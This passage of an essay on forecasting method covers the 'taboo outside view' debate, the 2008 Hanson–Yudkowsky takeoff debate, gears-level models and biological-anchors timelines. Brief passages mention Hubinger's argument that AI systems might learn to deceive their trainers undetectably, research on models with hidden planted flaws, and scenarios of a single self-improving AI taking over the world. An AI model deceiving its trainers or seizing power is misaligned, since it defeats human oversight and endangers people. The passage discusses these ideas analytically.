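Kokotajlo thought that each of the methods, including distrust of strange claims, was appropriate in some situations, and he wanted people to name the one they were using. His suggested replacements include "reference class", "analogy", "trend extrapolation", "bias correction", "deference", "model", "intuition" and "wild guess". But he warned that people say "my model is" when they only mean "I think", and that "on priors" can be as vague as "on the outside view".

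Two of his suggestions fit Joan's case closely. He recommends "independent impression" in its usual sense, and "it seems to me that" for what you would believe if you were neither deferring to others nor correcting for your own biases. Joan could say that it seems to her there is a 65% chance, that her independent impression is 50%, and that she would bet at 35%.

Yudkowsky worried that people would relabel what they were already doing as "reference class forecasting", still picking whichever class gave the answer they wanted but now claiming the authority of the superforecasters. LessWrong's page on the inside/outside view distinction gives an example in which one person forecasts the effects of the Internet by comparing it to the invention of farming, and another by comparing it to television. Both can claim the outside view, and neither has any further argument to offer.

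Yudkowsky proposed that you are drawing an analogy if the new case differs from the examples in the class more than they differ from each other. He argued that in the experiments that made the outside view famous, people were predicting another case of the same kind, such as how late they would buy this year's Christmas presents given how late they had bought them in earlier years. Another commenter replied that this is a difference of degree, because even with presents you have to decide whether to count the last ten years, your adult life or your whole life.

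The commenter is right that some judgement always remains, and the students who finished their computer tutorial unusually early show that even a close match can mislead. But Yudkowsky's test is useful to Joan. Unlike automating most occupations in her reference class, automating AI research could speed up further automation, so she may have drawn an analogy when she lowered her figure to 50%. If she did, she should be less sure of the size of the change, though not necessarily reverse it.

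In response, Kokotajlo added "analogy" to his list. He still preferred "reference class" to "outside view", because saying "reference class" prompts people to ask which class you mean and why it is the best one.

An example from the same discussion shows how those questions can be useful. Some people had argued that AI systems had recently become about as intelligent as insects, just when computers had roughly matched the computing power of an insect's brain. They concluded that human-level AI should arrive when computers match the human brain. The commenter who had defended distrust of strange claims pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had already called machines insect-like in *Mind Children* (1988), and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had written in 1998 that computers reached roughly insect-level intelligence in the 1970s. If intelligent people have had this impression of such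 different machines, it isn't strong evidence about the latest ones.

Someone else replied that Bostrom had probably just meant "pretty dumb". The first commenter thought this was fair, and agreed that the old cases would matter less if people tested the newer claim rigorously. They could make progress because they were discussing particular examples, whereas neither could have checked a bare claim that the outside view favours longer timelines.

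### Replies to the proposed ban

The same commenter had rarely been confused by "outside view" in conversation, since people usually mentioned the trend or the experts they had in mind. The commenter thought the bigger problem was people saying "the outside view", as if there were only one, and credited Aird with the milder remedy of saying "an outside view".

In a critical review of *Taboo "Outside View"* on LessWrong, Alex Altair said the broad distinction was extremely helpful and objected to a permanent ban. Tabooing a word originally meant doing without it for a while to work out why you needed the concept. Altair pointed out that people also misuse "truth", "entropy" and "capitalism", which are still useful concepts. Altair also suspected that Kokotajlo had heard some of the listed uses only once. Altair would have asked people only to consider being more specific and to ask others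 what they mean. As Altair remembered it, people who brought up the slogan "taboo the outside view" tended to make conversations worse.

Kokotajlo called the moderate version "very sensible" but stood by his own. He thought the disagreement depended on what happens in practice, asked for examples and suggested a poll of the community would be ideal. Another reviewer of *Taboo "Outside View"* reported that mentioning it in a conversation had "immediately improved the discussion", and one reader had never heard anyone use the slogan. These reports are few and conflicting, so we can't say whether the ban has helped.

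Another reviewer liked the essay but kept using both terms, because the lists seemed to track a real difference between looking for patterns (the outside list) and looking for mechanisms (the inside list). The reviewer didn't think this made either list better or more scientific. Kahneman seems to have seen the distinction similarly. A commenter noted that *Noise*, which he co-wrote, sometimes uses "statistical thinking" and "causal thinking" instead.

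This explains most of the items, but not why deferring to many people is on one list and deferring to a few is on the other, since neither requires the person deferring to know anything about the mechanism. Kokotajlo accepted that something may connect the items on each list, but doubted that we could use it to judge how far to trust them. He also thought people disagreed too much about what the terms meant for the shorthand to save time.

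### What "inside view" meant originally

In August 2021 Kokotajlo applied his advice to Evan Hubinger's use of "inside view". Hubinger, an alignment researcher, had proposed training AI systems to find flaws that someone had deliberately hidden in a language model. He had written that his real reason for wanting this work was his "inside view", and that readers needn't accept all of it to like the proposal. Kokotajlo suggested he just say "real reason". Kokotajlo thought this use of "inside view" was common in the community but had little to do with the original meaning, and he noticed that his own lists didn't include it.

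Hubinger replied that he thought "inside view" had originally meant any method other than reference-class forecasting. He said he wasn't using it to mean "real reason", although his inside view was his real reason in this case. Kokotajlo said he regretted bringing it up. He had read the original texts differently, but his main point was that nobody could cite the experiments on late projects and biased pundits as grounds for trusting Hubinger's reason less. He conceded that it was "fair enough" if people still felt they needed the terms after reading his essay, although he wished they had invented new ones.

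Hubinger's definition is too broad, because deferring to a survey would count as an inside view. Kahneman and Lovallo used the term more narrowly, for a forecast built from the details of the case. But Hubinger was reasoning about a mechanism when he argued that AI systems might learn to deceive the people training them and explained why that would be hard to detect later. His use of the term was therefore closer to Kahneman and Lovallo's than Kokotajlo allowed. Kokotajlo was right that the evidence about overoptimistic plans has little bearing on an argument of this kind.

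### The same confusion in 2026

The June 2026 post about P(doom) that retold the bean jar story links to Kokotajlo's essay. The post still contrasts inside views built from a detailed model with "all-things-considered outside-views", and asks anyone averaging people's opinions to use the inside view.

A commenter who took part in the 2022 tournament on existential risk objected that this treats an outside view as just an aggregate of other people's opinions. The commenter formed outside views by deciding which past cases were relevant and how much weight to give each, such as what happened when humans met Neanderthals, or how well the first governments to train standing armies prevented those armies from staging coups. Some of this might overlap with what others had already considered, but some was the commenter's own work.

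The author agreed that many outside views don't come from combining other people's opinions, and admitted to having been "a bit sloppy", but still thought it important to distinguish different kinds of judgement to avoid double counting. That aim is sound, but the terms "inside view" and "outside view" make it harder to achieve. If the seminar asked Joan for her "inside view", she might well answer 65% and leave out the past cases she had counted herself. To get her 50%, the seminar would have to ask what she thinks before she defers to anyone.

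## The 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on how fast AI would take off

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias about whether an AI might improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. They called this "foom", and MIRI later collected their posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Much of the debate was about method. Hanson thought people could learn a lot about AI from the history of economic growth, while Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI would be too unlike anything in that history.

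In *Setting the Stage*, Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, and that somebody should already be working out how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this at less than 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky would say more than 10%. Hanson also expected growth to speed up enormously, but across the whole economy.

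### Growth in jumps

Hanson had been working on the idea for ten years. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. Nobody measured output for most of that time, so the early figures rely on estimates of population. He found that three long eras, each with its own steady doubling time, described the record well. He added an earlier era of animal brain growth, though he admitted that it wasn't obviously comparable.

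| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains (size, not output) | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

The world economy takes about 15 years to double. Hanson's curve gives a doubling time of 6.3 years because it places the present in the middle of a slow transition to full industrial growth. If the next jump in the growth rate is about as large as the earlier ones, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks after it.

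Someone in 1700 who knew only the first two jumps could have reasoned the same way. Dividing 909 years by 150 and by 250 gives a next doubling time of about four to six years. That is too fast by a factor of about three, but much closer to the truth than assuming that farming-era growth would continue. The forecaster would, however, have had to pick out the same eras without knowing that industry was coming.

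The one-to-two-week figure depends partly on the choice of model. Hanson also fitted a simpler model that adds four growth curves together, and it matched the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% rather than 1.7%. This model splits the industrial speed-up into two smaller jumps, of about 15 times and 4 times. If the next jump could resemble any of the earlier ones, the next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years.

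Hanson tested both models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and predicting the next century. The simpler model predicted that output would grow 35-fold, close to the actual 37-fold, while the one he preferred predicted only 22-fold. Both forecasts were for an era that had already begun, which is easier to predict than the start of a new one. His estimates of when the next era would start ranged from 1963 to 2162 across the two models.

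Hanson made the argument for general readers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), this time using the observed doubling time of 15 years. On those figures, farming sped up growth about 250 times and industry about 60 times. He concluded that the economy might soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month", although dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months.

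Growth statistics can't show whether one project would capture such a jump, so Hanson argued that point separately. He imagined a company called UberTool that secretly uses its tools to improve those same tools until it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 how computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to taking over an industry.

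Hanson's explanation was that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. He also thought that ideas spread to competitors. The first form of life apparently eliminated every rival, but the first farmers and industrialists didn't, which he thought was mainly because information spread much more easily by then.

One failed team is weak evidence, and Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's team differed importantly from an AI. He attributed the team's failure, and the success of human brains, partly to how quickly a competitor's output improves its own abilities. Inventing a better mouse made Engelbart's team only slightly better at inventing things.

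### The weak inside view

When the two met at a conference in Oxford, Hanson suggested checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted past growth rates. Yudkowsky was surprised, because it had never occurred to him that his theory should produce numbers. He explained why he thought it couldn't produce them in *The Weak Inside View*.

Engineers could calculate the path of the first moon rocket before launch because they could predict each part precisely. People planning a project much like earlier ones do better to use the outside view. But Yudkowsky thought that when something is new and its underlying causes have changed, people who try the outside view only end up arguing about which past cases are similar. He thought the best they can do is use what he called the *weak inside view*, which means reasoning about the causes and drawing rough conclusions where the arguments strongly favour one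 side.

Yudkowsky's main example was Moore's law. He wouldn't have bet against someone in 2008 who extended the trend to 2015. But he argued that human engineers produce the trend, and their brains ran at the same speed throughout the period the data covers. If better-designed minds that ran a million times faster took over the work, he was confident that progress would speed up. He wouldn't say by how much, since computing might also hit physical limits and stop.

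A reader defended Moore's law, arguing that computers already help to design chips and that each generation of chips needs more of that help just to keep the same pace. The reader added that people who had planned on faster or slower progress had fared badly. Yudkowsky replied that in ten years the faster minds could do ten million years of thinking, yet the trend would give them chips only a hundred times faster. He didn't know how to take the argument further.

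Yudkowsky had the better case in arguing that chips would improve faster if their designers thought a million times faster. It would be a remarkable coincidence if chip design became harder at exactly the rate needed to cancel out the speed-up. But building factories and testing chips would still take time, so progress could speed up by much less than a million-fold.

However, Hanson already agreed that growth would speed up. One reader remarked that an economy that doubles every week or two sounds like foom anyway. To defend a local takeoff, Yudkowsky had to show that one project would get far ahead of the others. The example of the fast engineers doesn't address this, because if every company had them, every company would speed up.

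Yudkowsky also argued for a fast takeoff on the basis of feedback. In *AI Go Foom*, Hanson summarised his understanding of the argument. A machine that can rewrite its own code gets better at improving itself as it gets smarter, so it eventually overtakes anything that grows more slowly. Yudkowsky's own version included a threshold. If an AI puts much of its effort into improving the process that improves it, he expected its progress to be flat below the threshold and explosive above it.

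A simple series shows how a threshold can arise. Suppose an AI's first improvement is worth one unit, and each improvement lets it find another that is *r* times as large. If *r* is 0.8, the total never exceeds five units. If *r* is 1.2, the total reaches about 187 units after twenty improvements and keeps growing.

A local takeoff requires *r* to be above 1 within a single project. If *r* is above 1 only when thousands of firms build on each other's discoveries, the result is closer to Hanson's economy-wide acceleration. Hanson couldn't estimate *r* for one project from his growth data because they came from whole economies, and Yudkowsky's rough causal reasoning didn't produce an estimate either.

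### Hammers and hemlock

Hanson disliked Yudkowsky's contrast between inside views and surface analogies. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, he argued that everyone reasons with abstractions, attending to some features of a thing and ignoring the rest. Comparing a hammer's colour and texture with those of a mask is superficial if you want to know how hard the hammer is to carry, but those features matter if you want to hang it on a wall as art. He thought economists' concepts for studying innovation and growth were the right ones for AI, and that in those terms the arrivals of humans, farming and industry were relevantly similar.

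Yudkowsky replied in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that people use causal reasoning to choose their abstractions. Hanson had said that how hard a hammer is to carry in a tool kit depends on its volume and mass. Yudkowsky pointed out that shape matters too, because a thin ten-foot pin has very little volume but is a nuisance to carry. You notice this by imagining trying to fit the pin into the kit.

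Yudkowsky also distinguished two ways to predict that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. You could rely on what happened to other people who drank it, or you could know enough chemistry to work out that a substance in hemlock will stop his nerves from controlling his muscles, even if you had never seen anyone drink it. Yudkowsky thought that grouping self-improving AI with farming and industry under the word "singularity" assumed most of what Hanson needed to prove.

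Hanson answered that his categories weren't arbitrary. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a system's abilities grow with its knowledge, and thousands of economists had spent decades testing concepts for such systems. Hanson added that few other analysts had adopted Yudkowsky's concepts and that nobody had tried them on a wide range of events.

This is a good reason to trust growth economics more than a new theory, other things being equal. It is a weaker reason when the subject is self-improving AI, because all the economies in those tests depended on human workers and inventors. That gives some reason to doubt Hanson's concepts, but it is not evidence for Yudkowsky's.

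Both men knew Aumann's theorem, and Yudkowsky alluded to it when he said they both knew that "disagreement is not allowed" and disagreed anyway. He guessed that they were relying on intuitions they found hard to put into words. He found the comparison between Engelbart's mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting".

### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2010, after another LessWrong user dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion, arguing that people have often predicted a new world and have always been wrong. He called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis", because each side can answer the other's reference class with a different one.

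| Who proposed it | Reference class | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| The LessWrong user | Beliefs that a new world is coming | Nothing dramatic will happen |
| Hanson | Past jumps in the rate of growth | The whole economy will speed up |
| Yudkowsky | The origin of life and the start of human design | Change will be far greater than people expect |

Yudkowsky offered the third reference class only to show how easy it is to propose one. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled one class and not the others. He preferred to argue directly about causes, even if that yielded only vague predictions.

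Yudkowsky argued that the studies of students and shoppers support the outside view only for another case of the same kind, a point he later repeated in reply to Kokotajlo's essay. He compared predicting such a case to drawing another ball from a barrel after seeing many balls from it. With self-improving AI, people can't agree on which barrel they are drawing from. A commenter replied that the outside view had done well on harder questions too, since Philip Tetlock had found that simple statistical models generally beat experts at forecasting political events. Those events were much more varied than student essays, although they still came from a world run by humans.

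A passage from June 2008 annoyed Yudkowsky most. In it, Hanson predicted that people would make excuses for treating the next jump as an exception. If every reason for thinking a case is special counts as an excuse, nobody can ever show that a case is special. Hanson protested that he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments and had never tried to end the discussion. He had a point, because when Yudkowsky asked him in 2008 how surprised he would be if his pattern broke, Hanson put the chance of a break at between a quarter and a half.

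Hanson also said that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. Outside views use surface features of widely known value, while inside views use more internal features and longer chains of inference. He thought the key issue was how well grounded a person's abstractions are. Yudkowsky asked how anyone was supposed to continue the debate once Hanson had declared his own abstractions closer to the surface. Yudkowsky suggested listing the underlying events as bare facts, without the labels, and asking how much they reveal about the future. He expected the inference from agriculture to self-improving AI to look weak in such a list, and he was probably right, but the inference from the origin of life to self-improving AI looks no stronger.

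Another reader proposed collecting past disputes of this kind and counting how often each side had been right. Yudkowsky had wondered about this in 2008 but couldn't think of a historical case. One possible case is Lewis's example of the atomic bomb, in which explosives experts would have extrapolated from the record of chemical explosives while physicists reasoned about a new cause. The physicists were right, but they could calculate from a well-tested theory, so their inside view was much stronger than Yudkowsky's.

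### The Lucas critique

In a 2013 technical report, which the book of the debate reprints, Yudkowsky compared his objection to the *Lucas critique* in economics. Economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher. But if a government lets prices rise faster to keep unemployment down, workers and firms come to expect the inflation and allow for it when they set wages and prices, so the benefit disappears. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that, in general, a pattern observed under one policy may not hold under another. Economists should therefore model how people make the decisions that produce the pattern, rather than rely on the pattern itself.

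By the same reasoning, growth rates recorded while humans did all the research may not hold once machines do it. This is a serious objection to simply extending the past century's growth, but it is less damaging to Hanson, who was extrapolating from earlier breaks in the trend. Farming and industry also changed what caused growth, as AI would. Yudkowsky could still answer that human brains did the inventing both times, and that AI would change the inventor itself.

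The Lucas critique is a reason to doubt that a pattern will continue, but forecasters need a model of the causes to predict what will replace it. Economists can at least check their models against countries that have tried different policies, while Yudkowsky had no earlier self-improving AIs to check his against. In the discussion of *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a later defender of Yudkowsky's side argued that we can learn things about an unprecedented future from basic computer science that we can't learn from historical trends. The defender thought that simple designs for very capable planners must exist, and asked why it should take long to reach the first one. But even if such designs exist, we can infer little from that about how long people will take to find one.

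### Was Hanson taking the outside view?

People often remember the debate as a contest between Hanson's outside view and Yudkowsky's inside view. In the thread *While I’ve written on this many times before*, a commenter on Hanson's 2023 restatement of his position described the disagreement as "an inside vs outside view thing". Another commenter thought three data points were too few to say much about how long the next transition would take.

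Hanson's growth eras are an outside view in the original sense, but he also took a fairly elaborate inside view of the mechanisms. In IEEE Spectrum, he asked what could make a whole economy grow so much faster. Improving a single industry wouldn't be enough, because each industry is only a small part of the economy. Wages account for about two thirds of income in rich countries, so he looked for something that could replace human labour. His candidate was the *brain emulation*, a computer model of a particular person's brain, built from a scan detailed enough for the model to behave as the original would. Factories could produce such workers much faster than parents and schools can, and the cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown.

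Hanson also deferred to others on some points. He expected emulations to come before hand-coded AI partly because he accepted the opinion of most older AI researchers that hand-coded AI was many decades away. He hadn't worked that part out for himself, so his forecast wasn't purely an independent impression either. *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, written by someone who debated him years later, reports that many connected claims and studies lay behind his answers.

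Yudkowsky also drew on history. He compared self-improving AI with the first molecule that copied itself, an event nobody could have predicted by extending earlier trends. He said the comparison showed only how large such a change could be, but it presumably also made a sudden takeover seem less far-fetched to him.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far to trust concepts that had worked elsewhere and how far to trust a new argument that seemed convincing. Hanson similarly said that they differed over how much to rely on their "own personal analysis".

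### How people have scored the debate

The 2023 LessWrong post *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* searched the 700-page book for predictions that events had since tested. For each one, the author asked whether Hanson's or Yudkowsky's followers would have been more surprised by what happened.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Who did better, according to the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
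| Would brain emulations come before other kinds of AI? | Slightly more likely than not | No | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Would AI projects find it easy to share knowledge and improvements? | Yes, as designs became more alike | No | Hanson |
| Would progress depend heavily on computing power? | Yes | Much less than on algorithms | Hanson |
| Would AI need the knowledge people have built up? | Yes | Much less | Unclear |

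The author gave Hanson a slight lead and thought the result supported Hanson's advice to rely on concepts that have already produced good predictions. But the sample is small, and the score depends on how much weight each row gets. One reader who had just looked through the debate again thought Yudkowsky came off better overall.

Several readers also disputed the verdict on sharing, pointing out that companies mostly train new systems from scratch and that merging two language models generally works only if the models started out the same. Others replied that hobbyists were already improving small models by training them on the output of GPT-4, a leading model at the time. Better methods spread even more easily, since most AI systems now use similar designs. This is the stronger evidence for Hanson, because a project will struggle to keep a long lead if its rivals can adopt its methods.

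Yudkowsky's worst prediction was probably about computing power. He had estimated that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. AI has since advanced largely by using vastly more computing power than that. He later put this down to the "cognitive limitations of the researchers", who hadn't found better methods. He may be right that better methods exist, but his estimate is then very hard to test, because he can blame any amount of computing on the researchers.

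In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play the board game Go better than any human without studying any human games. Yudkowsky said that this looked "a heck of a lot more like" his view than Hanson's, because the program had discarded centuries of human knowledge and improved. Hanson considered it very weak evidence, since he had always accepted that a narrow tool could progress quickly without such knowledge. Later language models learned from enormous amounts of human writing, which fits Hanson's view better.

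Yudkowsky has also said that GPT-3, an earlier language model, supports his view, because he had argued in the debate that fairly simple designs would work across many subjects. The 2023 post reports searching the book for this argument and not finding it, though Yudkowsky had made some related claims. He may have made the argument elsewhere, but people often misremember their own forecasts, as the study of President Nixon's visits found, so it is safer to rely on what they wrote at the time.

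A reader of the post was harsher, suggesting that if people still can't agree on which prediction came true, the predictions may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting.

### A local or an economy-wide takeoff

Neither man foresaw the kind of AI that followed. Hanson thought emulated brains would probably come first, and Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an AI by hand after a few deep insights. Companies instead trained large neural networks on human text and other data, using huge numbers of chips.

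Hanson's 2019 estimate that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, reported in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, also now looks far too long. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his 2023 restatement, in which he expected the next transition "sometime in the next few centuries", after which the economy might double every few months or faster.

In the 2025 podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu discuss extrapolating another trend, the share of the economy that AI has automated. They describe this as the kind of extrapolation Hanson likes. AI had automated so little by then that this method suggests full automation will take centuries. They reject that conclusion and prefer to count how many major abilities AI has gained and how many it still lacks.

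Hanson still thinks a local takeoff is unlikely. *What are reasonable AI fears* quotes him in 2023 as saying that three things are each quite rare: very sudden advances, technologies that improve abilities across the board, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. If each had an independent one in ten chance, the chance of all three together would be one in a thousand. But a commenter pointed out that an AI able to improve itself might well bring about the first two together. If those two always occurred together, the chance of all three would be one in a hundred.

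Yudkowsky hasn't changed his basic story much either. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would kill us all. Asterisk's review, *More Was Possible*, says that roughly the first two thirds of the book repeat the story that circulated on blogs and mailing lists between 2005 and 2008.

By late 2026, several companies had built highly capable general systems, and none was far ahead of the others. Hanson would have expected this. It is some evidence against a takeoff from a small team in a basement, but weaker evidence against a later local takeoff. One defender of the fast view found the smoothness of progress so far mildly surprising, but pointed out that rapid change was supposed to begin only once AI could do AI research well enough to improve itself.

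One alignment researcher still expects a sudden takeoff, but from a new kind of AI rather than today's language models. In 2025 the researcher conceded that inventors rarely miss a hugely profitable breakthrough for years, but gave a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. Someone with this view can accept everything that has happened since 2008 and still expect a sudden takeoff.

The economy hasn't entered a new era either. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, say that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way. They nonetheless consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 or 5% as a more reasonable figure. Even at 5% a year, an economy takes about 14 years to double, far longer than in Hanson's next era. But Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*,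 reports a warning from Anton Korinek, an economist at Anthropic, that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years.

Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups still disagree widely even when they have an incentive to find common ground, perhaps because they start with different beliefs about the world, not just about AI. Hanson and Yudkowsky were an early example. They argued about takeoff again in person in 2011, and Yudkowsky had a similar argument with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, in 2021.

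If Moll and Imas are right, AI's abilities can improve sharply while economic output barely changes, so growth figures would be a poor early warning of a local takeoff. The gap between the leading AI project and its closest rivals, as AI takes over more of the research, would be a more useful sign. Hanson's view becomes more likely if rivals keep catching up within months, and Yudkowsky's if the lead keeps widening, though by the time a widening lead was obvious there might be little time left to act.

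## Causal models and trend lines in AI forecasts

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about when to extend a trend and when to reason about its causes, but few of their predictions were precise enough to settle much. AI forecasters have since used both methods to make predictions with dates and probabilities, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the methods roughly.

### What makes a model gears-level

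A *gears-level model* describes which parts of a system cause which effects. The term comes from an example in *Gears in understanding* (Valentine, 2017), a LessWrong post. A closed box has a gear sticking out at each end, and you want to know which way the right gear will turn if you turn the left one anticlockwise. You can only guess, so if someone looks inside and says "clockwise", you should probably believe them, and more so if other people look and agree.

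Then you open the box and see an odd number of gears meshed in a row. Neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, so the right gear must turn anticlockwise, like the left one. Joe and your model can't both be right, however many people agree with him.

Valentine offers three tests for a model of this kind. The first is how much else you would learn if it made a wrong prediction. If the right gear did turn clockwise, you would know that something specific was wrong with your picture, such as a gear sliding along a track instead of rotating. The second is whether you can imagine the model being accurate with a different value for one of its variables, which you can't do with the gears. The third is whether you could work out a value again after forgetting it. A child who carries the 1 in addition only because the teacher said so would fail this test, even if every sum is correct.

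Models pass these tests to different degrees, and Valentine warns that a model can pass them and still be inaccurate. He also thinks that once you have good evidence that your model fits the facts, you can disregard many people's opinions. That advice is sound when you can check the model directly, as you can by opening the box. Joan can't check hers against the next six years of AI research, so when it conflicts with her colleagues' 20%, she can't tell who is wrong.

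### What each kind of evidence costs

*Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* (Wentworth, 2019) compares two ways of solving a maze. You can try paths and back out of dead ends, which is fine if you only need to solve the maze once. Or you can search for a long chain of walls with a single gap, which may take as long as solving the maze. But every route from one side of the chain to the other must go through the gap, so finding it speeds up all your later searches, wherever they start and finish.

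Wentworth sees the same trade-off in business. A company that refinances car loans could test hundreds of advertisements and keep the ones that work, or it could build a causal model of what happens to people after they take out a loan. Testing is cheaper and pays off immediately. But if conditions change, for example because the company moves to a new advertising channel and reaches different people, it has to test everything again, while most of the causal model should still hold.

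The alternative is *black-box evidence*, meaning evidence about outputs, such as trends, track records and correlations, without an account of what produces them. Wentworth gives a good example of its value. People in South America prepared manioc, a starchy root, using slow steps that had no apparent purpose but removed its cyanide. They may not have been able to explain why the method worked. The Portuguese took the plant to Africa without the steps, and people who ate a lot of it over many years fell ill from the cyanide.

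Black-box evidence usually takes little effort to gather. In *When Gears Go Wrong* (2020), mr-hire plays devil's advocate and argues that building gears-level models is mostly a waste outside one's own field and most important problems. By mr-hire's estimate, learning only a model's inputs and outputs gives 80% of the benefit for 20% of the effort, though these percentages are a rule of thumb.

Outsiders can also check black-box evidence more easily than causal models. Someone might need weeks to understand a colleague's model of AI research and still miss the assumption that matters, but anyone can compare a trend line with the next data point. And a trend can continue even if everyone's explanation of it is wrong.

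### A tank with a leak and a second pump

Suppose a pump is filling a tank with a base of one square metre. The pump is labelled as delivering 300 litres an hour, so an engineer expects the water to rise by 30 centimetres an hour. A neighbour who knows nothing about pumps reads a ruler on the side of the tank and finds that the water is rising by 24 centimetres an hour.

The tank loses 60 litres an hour through a leak. The engineer's model left out the leak, while the neighbour's readings included its effect without anybody having to know about it. Once the engineer corrects the model, the two agree that the water will reach 120 centimetres after five hours.

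But the engineer also knows that a float switch is set to start a second, identical pump at 120 centimetres. If the switch works, the water should then rise by 54 centimetres an hour and reach 390 centimetres ten hours after the start. The neighbour extends the trend and expects 240, which will be right if somebody has disconnected the switch. The readings from the first five hours fit both forecasts equally well.

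People who forecast AI progress face both problems. Their causal models may all omit something that affects progress, and extrapolating past trends could give the wrong answer if AI that does AI research speeds progress up.

### Forecasts based on the human brain

Some of the oldest forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive combine a hardware trend with an estimate of how much computing power intelligence requires. In *Mind Children*, Moravec used what scientists knew about the retina to estimate that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and human-level AI to arrive with them. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, according to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), but human-level AI didn't arrive with them.

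The inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, made similar forecasts around 2000. Ajeya Cotra's later report on biological anchors, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, develops their approach in more detail.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Date for human-level or transformative AI | How it looks in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | 2010 | Much too early; in 1999 he changed it to 2040 |
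| Kurzweil | 1999 | 2029 | Not yet due, and plausible |
| Legg | 2001 | 50% by 2028 | Not yet due, and plausible |
| Cotra | 2020 | 50% by about 2050 | Probably much too late |

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) says this way of forecasting has a "surprisingly good track record", especially compared with what most people would have said at the time. Kurzweil and Legg deserve that praise, but the dates they predicted have not arrived, and people tend to remember the old forecasts that still look good.

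These forecasts are not very sensitive to errors about the brain. If computing power doubles every year, a thousandfold error in estimating the brain's computing power moves the date by only ten years. The forecasts are more sensitive to a change in what drives the trend. At a talk in about 2004, Yudkowsky raised with Kurzweil the same objection about Moore's law and faster minds that he later raised in his debate with Hanson. Kurzweil replied that faster research was what would keep the trend on track. Nobody can test either view until AI does most chip design.

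### What went wrong with biological anchors

Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI able to transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, by combining several estimates based on, for example, the human brain and all of animal evolution. She then projected the growth of *effective compute*, the amount of computing developers can use multiplied by how efficiently their methods use it. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reports that she gave such an AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and an almost 80% chance by 2100.

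Yudkowsky replied in 2021 with a mostly imaginary dialogue between himself and several generations of forecasters. He argued that when AI arrives depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires given that knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first of these. He wrote that "this trick just never works," and compared the anchors to reasoning that because a brain uses about 20 watts, AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy so differently that comparing their wattage is worthless, and he expected them to use computation just as differently.

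Yudkowsky also thought that an estimate based on today's methods would tend to be too late, because people keep finding methods that need less computing power. Cotra had allowed for this by assuming that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two or three years. Yudkowsky answered with an implication he clearly didn't believe: at that rate, somebody using the methods of 2006 could have played Go at a professional level with only 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading professional in 2016.

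Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) checks Cotra's assumptions against data from 2020 to 2025. She had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The amount of computing alone grew 3.6-fold a year. Better algorithms also made it about three times as efficient each year, whereas Cotra had expected an improvement of about 30%.

According to the post, the calculation spans about twelve powers of ten. Covering that range takes about 22 years at a steady growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. A hundredfold error in the amount of computing a mind needs would change either figure by less than four years. So the strange-looking anchors, which attracted much of the criticism, mattered less than the growth rate.

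Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper about image recognition, where the computing needed halved about every 16 months. She then assumed a slower rate because she thought progress on a transformative AI would be harder. She wrote that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people had already made the obvious savings.

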